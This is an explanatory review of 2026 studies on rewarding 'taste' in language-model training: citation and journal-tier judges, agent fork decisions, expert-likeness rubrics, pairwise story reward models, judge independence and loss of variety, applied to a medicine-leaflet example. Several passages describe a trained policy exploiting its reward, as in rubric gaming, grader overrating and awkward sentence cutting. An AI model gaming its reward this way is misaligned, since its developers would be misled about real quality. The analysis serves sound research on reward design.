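Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and year, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained a judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their 30-billion-parameter judge was right on 82.7% of new pairs, up from 69.7% before training, and on 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after the period the training data covered.

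They then used such a judge as the reward for a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy writes several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In an evaluation by an ensemble, the trained policies' ideas beat those of the untrained ones. But the new ideas had no citations, so this result forecasts their impact rather than measuring it.

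Matching papers by field and year removes two obvious distortions but leaves others. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly predicted more citations for a paper on a training algorithm than for one on synthetic data, partly because algorithms stay useful for longer. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't show whether either paper is right. A policy rewarded this way could learn to propose ideas about popular topics, whether or not they are good ideas.

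Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on a journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They use journals' decisions instead. For eight social sciences, they sorted journals into four tiers, reduced each paper to its research question and theoretical framing, and trained models to predict the tier from this text. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

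In management, the best single model scored 59.2% at predicting journals' past decisions, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members. This doesn't mean the model had better taste than the editors, because it had learned from 4,479 examples of such decisions. The journals had also seen the methods and results, which the panel had not, and each text received only about three expert ratings.

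The people in the study agreed barely more often than chance (kappa of 0.03 to 0.05). Individual ratings of an idea's promise would therefore fail the measurability test, although the journals' decisions were fairly predictable. Gong and colleagues call the journal tier a proxy for true quality. They trained evaluators, not writers, so their results can't show whether the predictions would stay accurate if a policy learned to raise them.

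The outcome of a long task is usually closer to what a developer wants. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning research. They looked for forks, which are points where an agent could have taken either of two directions and the record shows which was better. Some forks came from two attempts at the same task that diverged, and others from an agent that abandoned one approach and succeeded with another. From these forks they wrote 502 questions. In each, a model sees the work up to the fork and chooses a direction.

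A single outcome is a noisy label for a decision. Suppose one direction succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. If we try each once and keep only the cases where exactly one succeeds, the better direction wins in 36% of all cases and the worse one in 16%. The label is then wrong in 16/52, or 31%, of the cases we keep. Pan and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping a fork only if several language models agreed that the full record supported the label. The tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, the source of the software tasks.

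Pan and colleagues used these labels without turning them into a reward. They showed a model a description of the better direction, had it write out its reasoning, and trained a copy of the same model to reproduce that reasoning without the description. The copy reached 47.9% accuracy on tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 30.0% for the original model. An answer counted only if it was right with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

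The researchers then gave the trained copy's advice to an agent working on 41 unseen software tasks, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. They measured success with tests, so this gain doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the advice concerned forks that the researchers had found in earlier attempts at the same tasks, and an agent starting a new task would not know where the forks were.

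For the leaflet, the outcome could be whether patients take the medicine correctly. Comparing leaflets for different medicines would be misleading, because a once-a-day tablet is easier to take correctly than insulin. Giving patients different versions of the same leaflet at random would remove this problem. The comparison would show which version is more useful, though not necessarily which is better written.

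### Rewarding likeness to expert writing

Li, Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, removed a section from each of several well-written research papers and had language models write a replacement. When other models compared the two versions without a rubric, they preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. With a standard rubric written by a model, the replacement scored higher every time. Training a model with such judges would reward the style the researchers wanted to remove.

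Their method treats the expert's text as the better one by definition:

1. Take a passage by an expert and have a model write its own version from the same context.
2. Have a judge score both with a rubric written for that context.
3. Have another model revise the instructions for writing rubrics so that the expert's version scores higher and the model's lower.
4. Train a policy on the resulting rubrics, then look for new differences between its texts and the experts'.

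For stories, the test passages came from novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners. Scores are scaled so that the novelists' own text gets 10.0. The untrained Qwen model scored 2.8 and the trained one 8.2, ahead of the best commercial model tested, Claude Opus 5, at 6.8. A Qwen-family model was the judge in training, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 judged the final stories. But GPT-5.6 used the same story rubrics as in training, so the test can't detect anything those rubrics miss.

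The experiment with research papers provides a better check because the researchers produced three sets of rubrics. After training on the first set, the policy's score on that set rose from 8.1 to 11.0, but its score on the second fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets reversed that drop. The final policy scored 9.6 on the third set, which the researchers kept for testing, up from 8.4 before training. For Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, and the researchers suspect that the training judge was too weak.

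This method relies on impression partly in deciding who counts as an expert. The researchers used prizes to identify experts for the novels in the test, but for research papers they used a language model's overall rating of the writing. The method can also turn a common difference into a strict rule. One optimised set of instructions treats any mention of the authors' own method in a related-work section as a critical failure, although a short comparison with earlier methods can help the reader.

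### Why likeness also needed program checks

The rubrics improved the policy's scores but changed its sentences in ways the judge did not penalise. The researchers measured these changes with a program, then tried a second version of the reward. This version multiplied the judge's score by a factor based on how closely the text's surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, matched those of the novelist's passage. If the judge gives a story 8 and the factor is 0.6, the reward is 4.8.

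| Feature | Novelists | Untrained model | Trained with judge only | Trained with judge and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Overall surface likeness | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

With the judge alone, the policy went from writing sentences that were too short to writing ones that were much too long, and its overall surface likeness fell. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program, so the judge's score did not reflect the problem. A program suits this part of the reward because it counts exactly and can compare each text with good writing in the same context.

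The factor has weaknesses. A policy can reach the right average sentence length by cutting sentences in awkward places. Some features also hardly improved. Dashes, for example, rose only from 0.14 to 0.20 per 100 words, compared with the novelists' 0.54.

### Comparisons and reward models for stories

A developer can also base the reward directly on which stories people prefer. Li, Lei and colleagues began with more than 4,000 pairs of stories, and a professional screenwriter had chosen the better story in each pair. They trained a reward model to write an analysis of both stories before choosing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the example analyses, and the researchers kept only those that led to the screenwriter's choice regardless of which story came first. In later training, they added pairs on which several language models agreed.

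On 500 new pairs, this reward model matched the screenwriters' choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional reward model matched them 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Stories from a policy trained with the new reward model also won 62.7% of comparisons against stories from a policy trained the same way with the conventional one. But the new reward model still disagreed with the screenwriters on nearly a third of pairs, and a policy could learn to exploit those errors.

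GRPO needs a numerical reward for each rollout, but a comparison only identifies a winner. Li, Lei and colleagues used a method they credit to *Writing-Zero* (2025). The method picks one rollout in the group at random as a reference, then gives every other rollout +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. For eight rollouts, this takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. But the rewards depend on which rollout is the reference. If it is the worst story, the other seven all receive +1, and the policy learns nothing about which of them is best.

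Motwani and colleagues compare every pair, and use a frozen copy of the untrained policy as the judge. They rely on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. If $W_m$ is the share of the other rollouts that a story beats on criterion $m$, and there are $k$ criteria so far (two or more), the reward is

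$$r = \frac{1}{2}\,W_k + \frac{1}{2(k-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{k-1} W_m$$

The newest criterion therefore has half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. With five criteria, the newest counts for 1/2 and each of the others for 1/8.

When the researchers trained models on one criterion at a time, performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. They chose 100 steps for this reason. Changing the target before quality falls should leave the policy less time to exploit any one criterion.

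On a fiction benchmark with GPT-5.2 as the judge, stories by the trained 4-billion-parameter model beat the untrained model's 73.9% of the time. This fell to 69.6% without the gradual introduction of criteria and to 55.7% with marks instead of comparisons, so the comparisons contributed most. On health questions, using marks instead of comparisons made much less difference, reducing the improvement from 14.6% to 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because health criteria are easier to verify. A leaflet designer might therefore use marks for the warnings and comparisons for the tone.

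Comparisons make training harder to monitor. If every comparison has one winner, the average share of wins in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the stories are. A designer can't see improvement in the average reward, or notice a sudden jump that would be a reason to pause the run. The judge also has to pick a winner when two stories are equally good, which adds noise.

### Leaving the choice with people

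An editor could choose among several leaflets that have all passed the measurable checks. This option relies on judgement more than the others do, but it satisfies even the strict form of the rule because the choice stays out of the reward, as it does when experts choose which finished model to release. If the developer later trains on the editor's saved choices, they no longer stay out of the reward.

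Training for taste doesn't require an editor to judge every text. Gong and colleagues found that the models in their study were considerably more accurate when they were more confident, so they suggest letting a model handle the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to people. For the leaflet, a grader could decide when one version clearly reads better and leave close calls to the editor. The designer would have to keep testing whether the grader's confidence is justified, since a policy trained against the grader could learn to write texts that the grader confidently overrates.

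People can also contribute before the model starts writing. In another part of *Aligning Autoresearch*, an AI agent designed benchmarks for other agents, and harder benchmarks counted as better if they passed validity checks. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the benchmark the agent designed alone, 83.1 when a person gave the agent a one-sentence aim, and 65.9 when a person gave it a detailed plan and a list of sources. Part of the difference may be because the agent working alone chose a different subject. If the result carries over to writing, an editor's specific request, such as putting the overdose instructions first, will help more than a general one, such as making the leaflet warmer.

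### Who judged the results

A judge from the same model family as the training grader may share its weaknesses, so a high score from it proves little. The studies differ a great deal in how closely the judge is related to the grader.

| Study | Grader or teacher in training | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | A judge trained on citations | An ensemble evaluation of the ideas |
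| Gong and colleagues | Journal decisions (no writer trained) | Journal decisions on later papers |
| Pan and colleagues | A model that knew the better direction | Software tests |
| Li, Jin and colleagues | A Qwen judge with learned rubrics | GPT-5.6 with rubrics, and the researchers themselves |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | A reward model for stories | Human annotators, on 300 prompts |
| Motwani and colleagues | The untrained policy | Several language models, and three professional annotators |

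The strongest human evidence comes from Motwani and colleagues. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If they never called a tie, two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.53. Experts agree about as much when they grade skills such as project management, even though these annotators were choosing the better story overall.

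The language-model judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 gave the trained model's stories an average mark of 50.1 out of 100, compared with 45.4 for the untrained model's. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the trained model's stories a slightly lower average than the untrained model's, 40.0 compared with 40.8, but preferred the trained model in 59.2% of direct comparisons. A designer who relied on one judge and one kind of score could have concluded either that training improved the stories or that it didn't.

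In *Aligning Autoresearch*, the researchers themselves compared texts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's story in 19 of 20 pairs and its section of a research paper in 16 of 18. These margins are too large to be chance, but the researchers knew what their method was meant to achieve. The stories may also have come from the policy trained with the judge alone, whose sentences were twice as long as the untrained model's, and this could have revealed which model wrote them. Both comparisons were against the untrained model, so they don't show that readers would prefer the trained model to a leading commercial one.

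### Loss of variety

A policy can win most comparisons and still write much the same story every time. If a judge likes twist endings, training may teach the policy to put one in every story, and a reader who sees only two stories won't notice the pattern. The rewards described here don't explicitly favour a varied group of stories over a group of similar ones.

Motwani and colleagues tracked *entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training on a fixed rubric reduced entropy to 73% of its starting value, while their own method kept it at 93%. This is encouraging, but a policy can vary its wording and still repeat its plots. They also added a reward for exploration, which raised the score on one writing benchmark from 80.9 to 82.2 but reduced the win rate on another from 73.9% to 60.0%, so encouraging variety may worsen performance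 on some tasks.

The trained policy in *Aligning Autoresearch* also used a slightly narrower vocabulary. Distinct words made up 58% of all words in both the novelists' passages and the untrained model's, but 55% in the trained model's. Adding the program checks did not reverse the drop (54%).

These figures measure the choice of tokens or the words in single passages. To find out whether the texts have become alike, a designer would have to collect several texts from each prompt, before and after training, and have readers look for repeated openings, plots or images. Some repetition is useful in leaflets because patients can find the overdose instructions in the same place each time. It is more worrying if every leaflet has the same reassuring paragraph, whatever the risks of the medicine.

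### An order of decisions

For a quality such as the leaflet's style, these results suggest the following order.

1. Have several readers choose independently between leaflets that have already passed the measurable checks. If they rarely agree, leave the quality out of the reward and let an editor choose. This is a precaution, since journal decisions were predictable even though individual raters hardly agreed.
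2. If readers do agree, start by training on chosen examples, and compare the style before and after reinforcement. There is evidence that reinforcement can damage style, but whether examples are enough depends on the task.
3. Add limits for countable faults, based on their rates in good leaflets. One study shows that program checks can correct surface habits that a judge misses. It doesn't show that readers prefer the corrected texts, so this step rests partly on caution.
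4. If readers still find the leaflets poor, add a reward based on comparisons, and test its judge on the readers' own choices first. Two studies in which people judged the stories support this step for fiction, but there is no such evidence for leaflets.
5. Reward likeness to experts only if there are plenty of excellent leaflets and a strong judge. The evidence is promising but comes mostly from model judges and the researchers' own comparisons.
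6. Use outcomes such as correct doses taken only when patients receive versions of the same leaflet at random. This is a precaution against rewarding an easy medicine or a lucky result.
7. Keep training on any one criterion short. Motwani and colleagues' 100 steps are evidence from small models writing fiction, so the designer should look for the turning point in each new task.
8. Before release, have readers who took no part in the design compare the leaflets without knowing their origin, then read many of them in a row. The value of independent readers is well supported. Reading for sameness is a precaution, because pairwise comparisons can't reveal it.
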